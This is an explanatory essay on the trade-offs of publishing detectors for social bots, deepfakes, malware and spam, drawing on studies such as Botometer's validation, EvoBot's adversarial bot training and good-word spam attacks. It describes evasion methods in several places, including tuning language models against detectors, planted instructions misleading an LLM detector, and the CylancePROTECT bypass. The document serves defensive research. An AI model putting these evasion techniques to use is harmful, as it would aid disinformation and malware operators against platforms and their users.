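*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) describes a coordinated campaign by accounts linked to Uganda's government during the 2021 election. Facebook suspended the accounts, and the authorities then blocked Facebook. The government was reacting to a removal, and because it controlled access to the network, it had no need to make its accounts harder to detect.

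More recent operations have adopted AI, but this is not the same as learning from detectors. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state media network, used it to produce articles. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no measurable loss of credibility among readers.

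Better tools can remove the published signs that detectors rely on, even when operators aren't trying to evade detection. Platforms look for duplicated text and accounts that post at uniform times, and a language model can vary the wording and timing of every post. An operator who adopts a language model to save labour also becomes harder to detect.

Schroeder and colleagues arrange AI-assisted operations on a ladder of four levels:

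1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct many accounts that have distinct invented identities.
3. AI agents change their messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision.
4. AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

Operations at the third level could make published detectors more dangerous, because their agents could run a detector on every draft and revise the draft without a person having to read a paper. The October 2026 paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. Such swarms remain mostly experimental, although the parts needed to build them are getting cheaper and better.

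The researchers expect mixed operations to come first, in which AI drafts the messages and influencers, activists or ordinary citizens choose, edit and post them. A detector that looks for automated accounts will correctly score these accounts as human, because real people run them. An operator who can recruit enough people can therefore evade such a detector whether or not its workings are published.

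## What publication gives defenders

Once a detector is published, other researchers look for its mistakes or invent evasive bots to retrain it on, and journalists and small platforms use it because they can't build their own. Much of the evidence about finding mistakes comes from Botometer, the Twitter bot checker that researchers at Indiana University ran.

### Botometer and its users

Botometer opened in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Anyone could look up an account on the website or have a program send account names in bulk. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes how its makers kept it up to date. They trained the first version on about 41,000 accounts, more than half of them spammers that earlier researchers had lured with decoy accounts. In 2016 they added 2,573 accounts that people had labelled by hand. For the May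 2018 version, they added more spam bots, purchased followers, pornographic bots and celebrities.

It also added 529 accounts from users' feedback about Botometer's mistakes. One of the makers labelled 386 of them as people and 143 as bots by hand. Users therefore gave the service examples it found difficult, which the owner of a private detector would have to find alone.

Feedback also showed that many people read a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance that the account was a bot, when it meant that 30% of the program's decision trees had classified it as one. The makers responded by adding an estimate of the probability, which assumes that 15% of Twitter accounts are bots.

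By then Botometer was handling more than 250,000 requests a day, though its website had only about 500 daily visits, so most requests came from other software. In a 2018 survey of 731 visitors, over 80% thought it was accurate. The respondents had chosen to use it, however, and usually had no way to check its answers.

### What outsiders found

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on accounts whose owners were known. In April 2018, at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter as bots. In May 2019 it flagged 0.4%.

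The 2018 version, with its 5,970 celebrity accounts, came out between the two tests. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's makers had also added the members of Congress to the training data, which would have corrected the test result without necessarily making the detector more accurate on other accounts. Their other results from May 2019 fit this suspicion, since Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa.

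Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found a similar gap when they had Botometer score the same accounts every night for three months in 2019. It distinguished openly declared bots from US politicians with an AUROC of 0.93, but from German politicians with an AUROC of only 0.77. They calculated that if 15% of accounts were bots, a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, would miss about 80% of the bots, and about 41% of the flagged accounts would belong to people. Over the three months, 27% of the declared bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

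Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser examined the accounts of the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found automation in one, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

Gallwitz and Kreil then checked accounts that Botometer had flagged in real research. One study had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were social bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated its method in 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and concluded that none was a bot. A second research group had counted bots in discussions of vaccines and shared its list. Of 121 accounts sampled from that list, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no automation, and the other five used harmless automation, such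 as posting job openings.

The vaccine result is the stronger of the two because many of the account owners used their real names and had careers that Gallwitz and Kreil could confirm. More than a fifth of the flagged party followers had posted only once, which is too little to tell much about who runs an account, and some could have been bought.

### Whether critics could have tested a private detector

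Both teams depended on being able to send Botometer as many accounts as they liked, but neither needed its trained model. Gallwitz and Kreil also criticised Botometer's training data, which its developers had published. The largest group of "bots" in that data came from a study that had called the accounts "content polluters" and never said they were automated.

Outsiders can't test a platform's private detector in this way. They see individual mistakes when a user complains about losing an account, but they can't choose a sample of genuine users and count how many the detector would flag. Nor can they reproduce Meta's estimate that 91% of its enforcement actions are correct. Platforms may also have reasons to misrepresent how many bots they have, as Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. When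 Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company put bots at under 5% of the users it could earn money from, and he said the share was much higher. The public had no access to Twitter's detector or data to check either claim.

A platform's own staff could run all of these tests, and may well do so, but they choose which groups to test and whether to tell anyone. Staff at a company that works mainly in English may never think to check German politicians.

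It is hard to allow such tests while keeping out evaders, because critics need a lot of queries too. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected about 375,000 scores, and Gallwitz and Kreil scored 522,000 accounts for the party study alone. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would have held up Nicks and colleagues' evader for only ten days but delayed the party study by almost a year and a half. To stop evaders without blocking critics, the limit would have to depend on who was asking, and the owner could then turn away unfriendly critics.

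### Flaws in the public datasets

Researchers have trained and tested most academic bot detectors on a small set of public datasets. Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used at least one of the datasets they examined. They tested how well a very simple program could tell bots from humans in each dataset, using at most four yes-or-no questions per account.

On a dataset that Cresci and colleagues published in 2017, asking a single question about each account was enough to tell bots from humans with 98% accuracy, about two points less than the best neural network. One such question was whether the account had used the word "earthquake". The dataset's genuine users, the same people GenBot imitated, came from a project on natural disasters. They were people who had tweeted about earthquakes and then answered an automated account that asked them for more information. A neural network trained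 on this dataset could reach near-perfect accuracy by learning which accounts talked about earthquakes.

TwiBot-20 has a similar flaw. A program that checks only whether an account is verified classifies 82% of the dataset's accounts correctly, compared with 87% for the best published detector. Data collection started from well-known users, and every verified account was automatically labelled as human. Some of the accuracy that detectors reach on TwiBot-20, including the defended detectors in the LSABRE study, may come from this shortcut.

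Hays and colleagues then tested a random forest on each of ten datasets after training it on the others. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of people correctly passed, so guessing gets 50%. The random forest scored 52% to 62% on seven datasets. It scored 77% to 84% on the other three, but those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. It used only four numbers per account, such as follower and tweet counts, so a detector with more information might do better.

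These results show defenders that a high score on one dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work on a live platform. They also mean that the public data are less useful to evaders than they seem. An operator who trains a surrogate on the 2017 dataset may produce bots that have learned to mention earthquakes, which won't help against a platform's detector.

### When Twitter closed its data

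Botometer's live service ended because Twitter cut off the free data access it relied on in 2023, not because of critics or evaders. The service had calculated each score from fresh Twitter data. Since June 2024, it has returned stored scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the *Botometer X Python API* from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. Users can still get a new score if they supply the account data themselves, according to the university's *Botometer Pro Api*. The observatory's *Archived Projects* page lists two related tools as unavailable, including BotSlayer, which people used to find coordinated Twitter accounts.

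A public account detector therefore needs both its makers' willingness to share it and a platform's cooperation. Two of Botometer's makers, Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer, have since worked on a detector that needs only the text of posts.

### Retraining on imitations of real people

To train that detector, Trokhymovych and colleagues collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 people in 36 Reddit and Telegram communities. A language model wrote a short profile of each person from some of their earlier conversations. Two other models, with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, then wrote replies that the person might have posted in place of each real message. Each model did this both with and without five similar conversations from the person's history to imitate. Filtering left 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages.

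The detectors they trained on these pairs reached an AUROC of up to 0.97 on similar messages but did less well on posts from the fox8 botnet, which were new to every detector in the comparison. The table gives each detector's AUROC on single fox8 posts and on whole accounts after averaging the scores of their posts.

| Detector | One post | Whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
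| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on reworded social media posts | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| GECScore | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| OSM-Det | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| New detector, XLM-RoBERTa version | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| New detector, Gemma 3 version | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| New detector, mBERT version | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Averaging helped every detector, and the mBERT version reached about 0.97 with just 20 posts per account.

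The realistic training data probably explain much of the improvement over existing detectors. OSM-Det had an AUROC of 0.999 on messages like those it was trained on, but only 0.62 on fox8 posts. The type of model also mattered. A classifier based on hand-made linguistic measures, such as those used in readability research, scored 0.60 on fox8 posts after training on the same imitations.

A platform should not be too reassured by the 0.99, because fox8 was a careless botnet from 2023. In the newer data, messages were harder to detect when the larger model wrote them or when the model had past conversations to imitate, and an operator today could combine the two.

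The paper's title calls this method adversarial, but the researchers only guessed how an operator would work and did not train the imitators against any detector. A platform could do the same privately, with far more data, so this gain doesn't depend on anyone publishing a detector. Publication did let the researchers compare their detectors with earlier ones that others had released, and test on real bots using the fox8 data.

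They published a trained detector and the program that generates the imitations, but withheld the messages to protect the users' privacy. They forbid using the detectors to tune language models to avoid detection, but they can't enforce this once someone has downloaded the detector. An operator could tune a language model against it, as Nicks and colleagues did with OpenAI's detector. The study did not test how well the detector would work against a model tuned this way.

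### Training a bot and a detector together

A more direct method is to train a bot and a detector against each other. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* with EvoBot, a version of Llama-2 that writes tweets to suit a given user's profile and contacts. In each of four rounds, EvoBot wrote several sets of tweets for an account and was trained to favor the set the detector scored as most human. The researchers then replaced the bots' tweets in their data with EvoBot's and trained a new classifier. The final detector averages this classifier with those from earlier rounds.

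Training against an evader raised the detector's F1 score from 0.42 to 0.56 on the original Twitter accounts with their original tweets. It also raised the score on two datasets the detector had never seen, from 0.15 to 0.29 on Cresci-15 and from 0.24 to 0.34 on TwiBot-20.

It was still a poor detector on the new datasets, with an accuracy of 44% on Cresci-15 and 53% on TwiBot-20. Calling every account a bot would have been more accurate, since bots make up 63% and 56% of these datasets in the versions that Hays and colleagues examined.

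EvoBot also improved faster than the detector. Each round's detector was trained on the previous round's bot and then tested on a new one. Its F1 fell from 0.85 at the start to 0.56 in the third round and 0.55 in the fourth. A platform would be in the same position if bot operators could train against each new version of its detector as soon as it came out.

Kong and colleagues controlled both sides, and a platform could run the same training without publishing its detector. Publication lets outsiders try attacks that the owner hasn't thought of. GenBot's makers, for example, showed that a detector could miss accounts whose actions were too random to be human, and the tests behind LSABRE showed that planted instructions could badly mislead a language model. Both defenders and operators can use such discoveries. Botometer's makers acknowledged in 2019 that research of this kind might inspire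 bot builders.

### People who can't build a detector

Many people who need a detector cannot build one. Leibowicz and colleagues list journalists, police, human rights investigators and fact-checkers, among others. Organisations that document abuses also want to show that their footage is genuine, because a government may dismiss it as fake. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that if researchers share too little, most of these people will miss the latest advances and fewer researchers will work on detection.

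Social scientists relied on public detectors too. *Insights into elections*, a study of Twitter during the 2018 US midterms, used Botometer, DeBot and Bot-hunter, three detectors built by other groups. DeBot's developers gave the researchers their entire archive of detected bots on request. Hays and colleagues note that studies in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* have used bot detection to separate people from bots before analysing how each behaves.

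Access to Botometer also spread its mistakes. By May 2022, a Google Scholar search for its two names returned 1,720 results. Gallwitz and Kreil found that most researchers they contacted would not share their lists of bots, so others could not check whether the accounts belonged to people. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports an AUROC of 0.99 for Botometer's fourth version in laboratory tests. It acknowledges that the scores are imprecise but still counts accounts above a threshold as bots. Access helps more when people check a sample of the results by hand, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend.

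A detector can be more useful to a journalist than to a platform even if its error rates are the same for both. On a platform where 5% of accounts are fake, about 42% of the accounts that Katyal's detector flags would belong to real people. If a journalist uses it on accounts that already look suspicious, and half of them are bots, only about 4% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

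These figures assume that the detector works as well on the investigator's material as in its tests. The Deepfake Detection Challenge shows how badly this assumption can fail. Facebook offered $1 million in prizes and based the final ranking on videos from real users. The entry that had come first on videos Facebook made itself fell to 905th, with an accuracy of about 57%. The winner, which had come fourth on Facebook's videos, was about 65% accurate on the users' videos.

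Secrecy would not have prevented the drop, since the users weren't trying to evade anything. But the competition revealed it. A company that had privately chosen the best performer on its own test videos would have picked the detector that did little better than guessing on real-world videos. Even the winner would be of limited use in a newsroom, because it would misjudge about one in three videos if half of them were fake.

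## How the malware field shares its detectors

Antivirus companies were deciding what to publish about their detectors long before anyone built a bot detector. *Malware* is software that harms the owner of the computer it runs on, for example by stealing passwords. Its writers have a commercial reason to test it against detectors before using it. Prosecutors and police have described that testing in detail, so the evidence about real evaders is better for malware than for bots.

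### What defenders publish and what they keep

The simplest malware detector is a *file hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. A defender who has identified one malicious file can use its hash to recognise every exact copy. If the malware's author changes a single byte, the hash no longer matches.

Defenders therefore also write rules that describe a whole family of files, usually in a format called YARA. A hypothetical YARA rule might flag any file under two megabytes that contains both the text "grab_pw_v3" and a particular sequence of twelve bytes. Sigma is a similar format for events in a computer's logs. A Sigma rule might flag a word processor that opens a command line, which legitimate documents rarely cause. Security firms also publish *indicators of compromise*, which are traces left by known attacks, such as web addresses and file names.

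An attacker who reads one of these knows exactly what to change, but some changes are much harder than others. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the clues by how hard they are for attackers to replace, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. Hashes are at the bottom, followed by internet addresses and domain names, and the attacker's habits are at the top. The author of the invented password stealer can delete "grab_pw_v3" in seconds. But if a rule describes the steps the program takes to reach the passwords, he has to find another way to steal them.

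Antivirus companies mostly keep their learned detectors private. *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* (2021) reports that it was difficult to find each company's methods on its website because companies rarely share them. Researchers have released their own learned detectors. In 2018 Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth, of the security company Endgame, published EMBER, a dataset of measurements from 1.1 million Windows programs, along with a model trained on it. They released hashes of the harmless programs instead of the programs themselves, which were under copyright.

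Attackers can still test against a private model if the company sells it as a product. Antivirus software runs on the customer's own computer, so anyone who buys a copy can test files on it as often as they like. A platform runs its bot detector on its own servers, and operators whose bots get caught can lose accounts. Secrecy therefore protects a platform's detector better than an antivirus company's.

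### One file in a public scanner

The author of the password stealer could find out which products detect it by buying dozens of them, or by uploading the file to VirusTotal, a free website that runs many antivirus engines at once. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) counted 76 engines from 72 companies.

When someone uploads a file, VirusTotal calculates its hash and checks whether it already has a report. If it doesn't, it sends the file to antivirus engines and stores their results, as *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) explains. If nine engines flag a piece of malware, its author can see which nine and what each one calls it. He can then remove a suspicious part, upload the new version and see whether the count falls to six. The count is effectively a detection score, and *WebAssembly Diversification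 for Malware Evasion* (2022) uses it to guide changes to malicious programs.

The upload also helps his opponents. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the companies that make the engines receive the results and use them to improve their products, and paying customers may get the file itself. *Nepenthes Honeypots based Botnet Detection* (2013) describes how a company could ask for every sample that its own engine had missed and another had flagged. Some companies received as many as 10,000 samples a day. In the example, nine detections are enough to alert the companies whose engines missed the file.

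An uploader can't get VirusTotal's antivirus verdicts without exposing the file. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a paid service that keeps files confidential, but the service's reports leave out those verdicts.

However, malware uploaded to VirusTotal for testing can remain useful for days. *WebAssembly Diversification for Malware Evasion* assumes an attacker who develops and uses an evasion in under an hour, while verdicts on VirusTotal typically take several days to change. A criminal who sends out his malware the same afternoon may have all the victims he needs before the verdicts change. Someone who has spent months on a tool and hopes to use it quietly for years loses much more by uploading it.

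Defenders also have to notice which of the samples they receive come from malware authors. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015) looked for malware authors among the users of Anubis, a free *sandbox* that ran suspicious programs in isolation and reported what they did. They started with 32 million samples and kept about 121,000 from ordinary users that VirusTotal and the antivirus company Symantec had not seen before. They grouped similar programs submitted within days of each other, then trained a classifier on 157 example groups to recognise software under development. It picked out 3,038 groups, of which 1,474 were malicious.

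In one case, someone compiled a program and submitted it to a sandbox 20 seconds later, then submitted a second version after about seven minutes and a third after another eight. Only the third was recognisably malicious. They seem to have been working out how to detect the sandbox before adding the harmful part.

Antivirus engines took 135 days on average to detect the malware in these groups. During that time, defenders had copies of the unfinished malware but did not recognise it. The count of 3,038 is rough because the classifier learned from so few examples, and the study left out *packed* programs, whose authors compress or encrypt them to hide their contents.

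### Getting companies to contribute

VirusTotal depends on antivirus companies supplying engines as well as using the results, but some used the results without supplying an engine. Graham Cluley, an independent security expert, told SecurityWeek that certain newer firms were "having their cake and eating it" by building products on other companies' verdicts while contributing nothing.

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) announced that scanning companies would have to put their own scanners on the public site to get other companies' results through VirusTotal's paid service. CrowdStrike joined with an engine that used machine learning instead of signatures, and its chief scientist told SecurityWeek that firms like his should give others access to their data. Joining let anyone, including malware authors, query the engine.

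Companies can limit what they reveal about their detectors by giving VirusTotal a different version from the one they sell. *Maat* (2020) tested a sample of malicious Android apps that BitDefender's engine had missed on VirusTotal, and the version in Google's app store detected 70% of them. VirusTotal warns that some engines have features that may not work on its site. Malware that gets a clean report there may therefore still be caught by the same companies' products on a victim's computer.

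### Scanners that share nothing

Malware authors could pay criminals to test their files without alerting antivirus companies. These *counter-antivirus services* installed many antivirus products on their own machines and switched off the features that report back to the manufacturers. Scan4you, which opened in 2009, promised to send no reports to antivirus companies. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, it checked files against more than 35 engines and charged 15 cents for one scan or $30 a month for 100,000. For Nicks and colleagues, 10,000 queries would have been more than enough to tune a language model against a detector. At Scan4you's monthly rate, that many queries would cost $3.

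The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes how customers used Scan4you. One tested malware that he or others then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from a retailer's stores, costing the retailer about $292 million. Another built Scan4you into the toolkit for Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers, so that Citadel's users could test their files without visiting the Scan4you website. Ruslans Bondars, who ran the service from Latvia, was sentenced in 2018. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion.

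Scan4you's customers paid for secrecy, but the service unintentionally leaked their plans to Trend Micro, a large antivirus company they wanted to evade. In 2012 Scan4you added a check on whether Trend Micro was blocking a given web address, and each check went to Trend Micro's own servers. The company's researchers noticed that someone in Latvia was checking malicious addresses minutes before criminals began using them, and they logged the requests for five years.

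The effect of closing such a service is less clear. When Scan4you went offline in May 2017, Trend Micro looked at whether its users had moved to the main remaining rival, VirusCheckMate. VirusCheckMate's traffic stayed flat through early June, and Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4you's users had stopped using such services altogether. That conclusion goes further than the data, which covered only web address checks over about a month. Some users may have set up private scanners, as several criminal groups had done before.

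Demand had not gone away by 2025. On 27 May that year, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains. Undercover purchases had confirmed that the sites were built for crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. One was AVCheck, which Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. Two others sold *crypting*, which disguises malware so that antivirus programs miss it. A customer could disguise a file with one service and check the result with another. The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to warn users off. In January 2026, the Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

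These cases are the best evidence that evaders use a detector's results when they can get them, and will pay to get them without exposing themselves. But Scan4you and AVCheck used commercial products that their makers had never published, so malware authors could train against them without a paper or public rule.

### Sharing with some people first

Defenders often share a detector with a limited group. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of colour labels that the sender puts on a warning or a rule:

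- **Red:** only the named recipients may see it.
- **Amber:** recipients may pass it on within their own organisation, and to clients who need it.
- **Green:** recipients may share it with other defenders but not publish it.
- **White**, now renamed **clear:** anyone may have it.

No technical measure enforces the labels. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* warns that someone who uploads a restricted document can be removed from the sender's list. Some organisations had automatically uploaded documents to VirusTotal, perhaps without realising that every business with a premium account could read them.

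Other defenders publish after a delay. Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks, releases its main set of rules to paying subscribers at once and to other registered users 30 days later. The delay may do little to slow attackers, who can also subscribe.

Delaying publication matters more when a takedown is coming. Trend Micro discovered Scan4you's leak in 2012, began sharing data with the FBI in 2014, and published its full account in 2018, after the arrests and the trial. If it had published in 2012, Bondars could have switched off the check and ended the best source of information about his customers. But other defenders spent those years without the full account.

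Practitioners who favour public rules point out that many organisations have no malware analyst. A small hospital can use a public Sigma rule on the day it appears, and when a rule flags harmless software, its users can report the mistake. VirusTotal compares its sandbox results with public Sigma rules, so its users benefit from the rules even if they have never heard of Sigma.

The main objection is that publication shows the attacker he has been found. cylab.be's *VirusTotal, what is it and what is it good for?* warns that attackers may watch VirusTotal for copies of their own tools. A company that uploads a file from a break-in may alert the intruder while he is still in its network. With a private detection rule, the company could instead trace every computer he had reached before locking him out.

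### How quickly attackers react to a report

Google's security researchers published a report on 7 May 2025 about LOSTKEYS, malware that a Russian state-backed group called COLDRIVER used to steal documents. They had seen it in January, March and April. *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) reports that COLDRIVER was using new malware five days after Google's report, and that Google had not seen LOSTKEYS again by October.

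The timing strongly suggests that COLDRIVER read the report, or at least heard about it. The group probably did not write the replacement in five days, though, and Shields notes that nobody knows how long the new malware had been in development. Publication may only have brought forward a change that the group was already planning. COLDRIVER lost a working tool, but Google saw it use the replacements more aggressively than in its earlier campaigns.

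In March 2025, a blog post described activity related to a North Korean hacking campaign that used fake job interviews. Within hours, the hackers registered several accounts with Validin, a company that tracks internet infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Exploit Threat Intel Platforms For Phishing*. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion found in *Contagious Interview* that the hackers worked in teams and watched Validin, VirusTotal and other services for signs that defenders had found their servers. The hackers knew that defenders could detect the servers but made only limited changes to hide them.

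So an attacker can follow the published research closely without becoming much harder to detect. The North Korean group may have found it less trouble to lose some servers than to run them more carefully, much as the operators of the Amazon spambots on Twitter had no reason to change their bots while nobody was removing them. Two groups are too few to show how quickly malware usually changes after a report, and both work for governments, so neither is typical of ordinary criminals.

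### A learned detector that outsiders took apart

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the security firm Skylight Cyber, showed how to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning. Its maker had not published the model, but Ashkenazy and Zini studied the copy that every customer receives. They found that the product made special allowances for certain kinds of harmless program, including a popular online game, so they copied text from the game's program file to the end of malicious files. The malware still worked, but the product now classified all ten of the most common malware programs of that May as safe, along with nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

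The maker announced a fix within days. It could correct this particular mistake because its own engineers had added the allowance for games. The broader weakness is harder to remove. Any detector that counts harmless features in a file's favour gives malware authors a reason to add them, and adding text to the end of a program is easy. Bot operators can do something similar when a detector gives credit for a verification badge or a long history of ordinary posts, though these are harder to acquire.

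### Why there is no patch for a published detector

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually follow *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. They tell the maker privately and either agree on a publication date or set a deadline. Google's Project Zero team, for example, gives companies 90 days. The maker writes a patch in that time, and the researchers then publish the details. Attackers use those details to exploit computers whose owners haven't updated, but the details become less useful to them as more computers get the patch.

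Publishing a detector differs from disclosing a software flaw because no update can stop evaders from using what they have learned about it. If Katyal had waited 90 days before releasing his account features, the release would have helped bot operators just as much. The owner can change the detector, but evaders can study the new version, and the old one may still be in use elsewhere.

A researcher who finds a way to fool a detector can report it privately, as with any other flaw, and the owner can retrain the detector before the researcher publishes. How well this works depends on the trick. In the Voight-Kampff competition, retraining stopped nearly all the small grammatical tricks but few of the texts in an unusual literary style.

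A takedown removes some of the risk of publishing a detector that has found a specific group of attackers, much as a patch does for a software vulnerability. Once police have seized the group's servers or a platform has removed its accounts, publishing the method can no longer help the group save them. It can still help the group in its next attempt, and anyone else who works the same way.

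## How spam filtering mixes open rules and private filters

Some email filters have been public for more than twenty years, long enough for us to see what spammers do with them. Anyone can install SpamAssassin, a free filter, and read its rules and weights. Gmail's classifiers are secret, but Google publishes its requirements for senders. Operators of blocklists, shared lists of addresses known for sending spam, publish the listings but not all of their methods.

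### How a filter scores a message

SpamAssassin includes a statistical filter based on the method in programmer Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 genuine ones and counted how often each word occurred in each set. A word's spam probability is its count in spam divided by the sum of that count and twice its count in genuine mail. The doubling makes the filter less likely to block genuine mail. A word that occurs 40 times in the spam and five times in the genuine mail gets 40 / (40 + 10), or 0.8.

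Bayes' rule then combines the words. If the filter treats them as independent, and treats spam and genuine mail as equally likely before reading the message, three words with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* give

*P(spam) = p₁p₂p₃ / (p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))*.

One spam message that Graham received contained "promotion" (0.99), "quality" (0.89) and "sorry" (0.08). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0705, and multiplying their complements (0.01, 0.11 and 0.92) gives 0.0010. The combined probability is 0.0705 / 0.0715, or about 0.99. Graham's threshold was 0.9, so his filter would mark the message as spam based on these three words alone.

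Adding "shortest", which the same message contained and which has a probability of about 0.05, lowers the total to 0.79, and the message passes. The real filter uses the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, so a spammer usually needs more than one good word. One spam message got through to Graham because it happened to mention Perl, Python and "morris", and he writes about programming languages and has a friend called Morris.

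### Padding spam with good words

Spammers soon began adding such words deliberately. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used the method above (naive Bayes), and the other used logistic regression, which weighs all the words together. They set both to flag 10% of genuine mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

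Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spam already contained many of them. Words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked far better, and a spammer can identify them from public text without testing the filter. He can do better by sending test messages to an account behind the filter. He finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds one dictionary word at a time, and keeps each word that gets the message delivered. A longer procedure picks out the strongest of these words.

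| How the spammer chooses words | Test messages | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public text, no testing | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by testing | 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The table shows how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through. The top row assumes that he picks the best collection of public text for each filter. With the worst of the four collections, he would need 257 and 735 words. Lowd and Meek point out that sending sixty thousand test messages is feasible for a spammer who wants to reach ten million people.

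The logistic regression filter made fewer mistakes on ordinary spam, but attackers who could test messages against it could fool it much more easily, because it put more weight on individual words. Measuring its accuracy on unaltered mail did not reveal this weakness.

In Lowd and Meek's tests, when the spammer could add up to 100 words to a message, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam and the other filter blocked almost none. After they retrained the filters on spam with added words, both blocked about as much as before the attack. They did not test a spammer who searches for new words after each retraining, and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" a filter can retrain faster than the spammer can find them.

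An earlier study, *Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), did let both sides adapt. They gave the spammer full knowledge of a naive Bayes filter and let him add up to 20 words per message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages without the added words and all 481 with them. They then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best response. For each message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into that one. It missed 93 of the padded messages and flagged no genuine mail.

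That filter knew the spammer's costs and assumed he would always make the best move, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. It also did worse when the spammer swapped words for synonyms, missing 164 spam messages. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the contest for many rounds, it never reached a stable state. The spammer's favourite good words began to count as signs of spam, so he dropped them, and after a round without them the filter treated them as innocent again.

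### A filter that anyone can read

SpamAssassin adds up the scores of every rule that matches a message and, by default, counts the message as spam at 5.0 points, according to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. A small neural network sets the scores from labelled mail, and SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* lists where to download them all. The filter also writes the matching rules and the total score into each message's headers (Egressif's *Spam filtering*), so a spammer who runs a copy can see which features to remove.

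Spammers seem to have used this less than one would expect. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), Justin Mason, one of SpamAssassin's developers, followed a single rule through mail from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule matched an odd way of formatting the divider between parts of a message, found in 17% of the team's spam and none of its genuine mail. It worked about equally well throughout the four months when its code was public but unreleased. It declined slowly after the September 2004 release and still caught a good share of spam eight months later. Mason chose this rule to show that some rules last, so it may not be typical.

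Another contributor, Loren Wilton, had a very different experience. He says in SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* that a rule posted in full on the users' mailing list usually lost about 80% of its effect within 16 hours and was nearly useless within a week. Rules that people could read in the released files did not fade like this. If he is right, some spammers were reading the list and reacting to it. But he gives no counts, and people may have tended to post rules for whatever spam was arriving that week, in which case the rules would have faded when that spam stopped.

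Mason thought many spammers were slow to react because they were running pirated copies of other people's spam software and couldn't get updates. He also thought SpamAssassin protected too few gullible people to be worth much effort to evade, compared with AOL, then a very large email provider with a secret filter.

There is good evidence that spammers worked on evading AOL's filter. Around 2002, they began adding random text to each copy of a message, which defeats filters that look for many identical copies. The SpamAssassin team assumed the target was one of the open-source filters of this kind. Mason (2004), in *Spam*, reports later finding the documentation for Send-Safe, a program for sending spam, which described the trick as a way past AOL's version and didn't mention the open ones. Although AOL's filter was secret, spammers could test it by opening AOL accounts and sending themselves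 messages. They targeted it because it covered more people than the open filters did.

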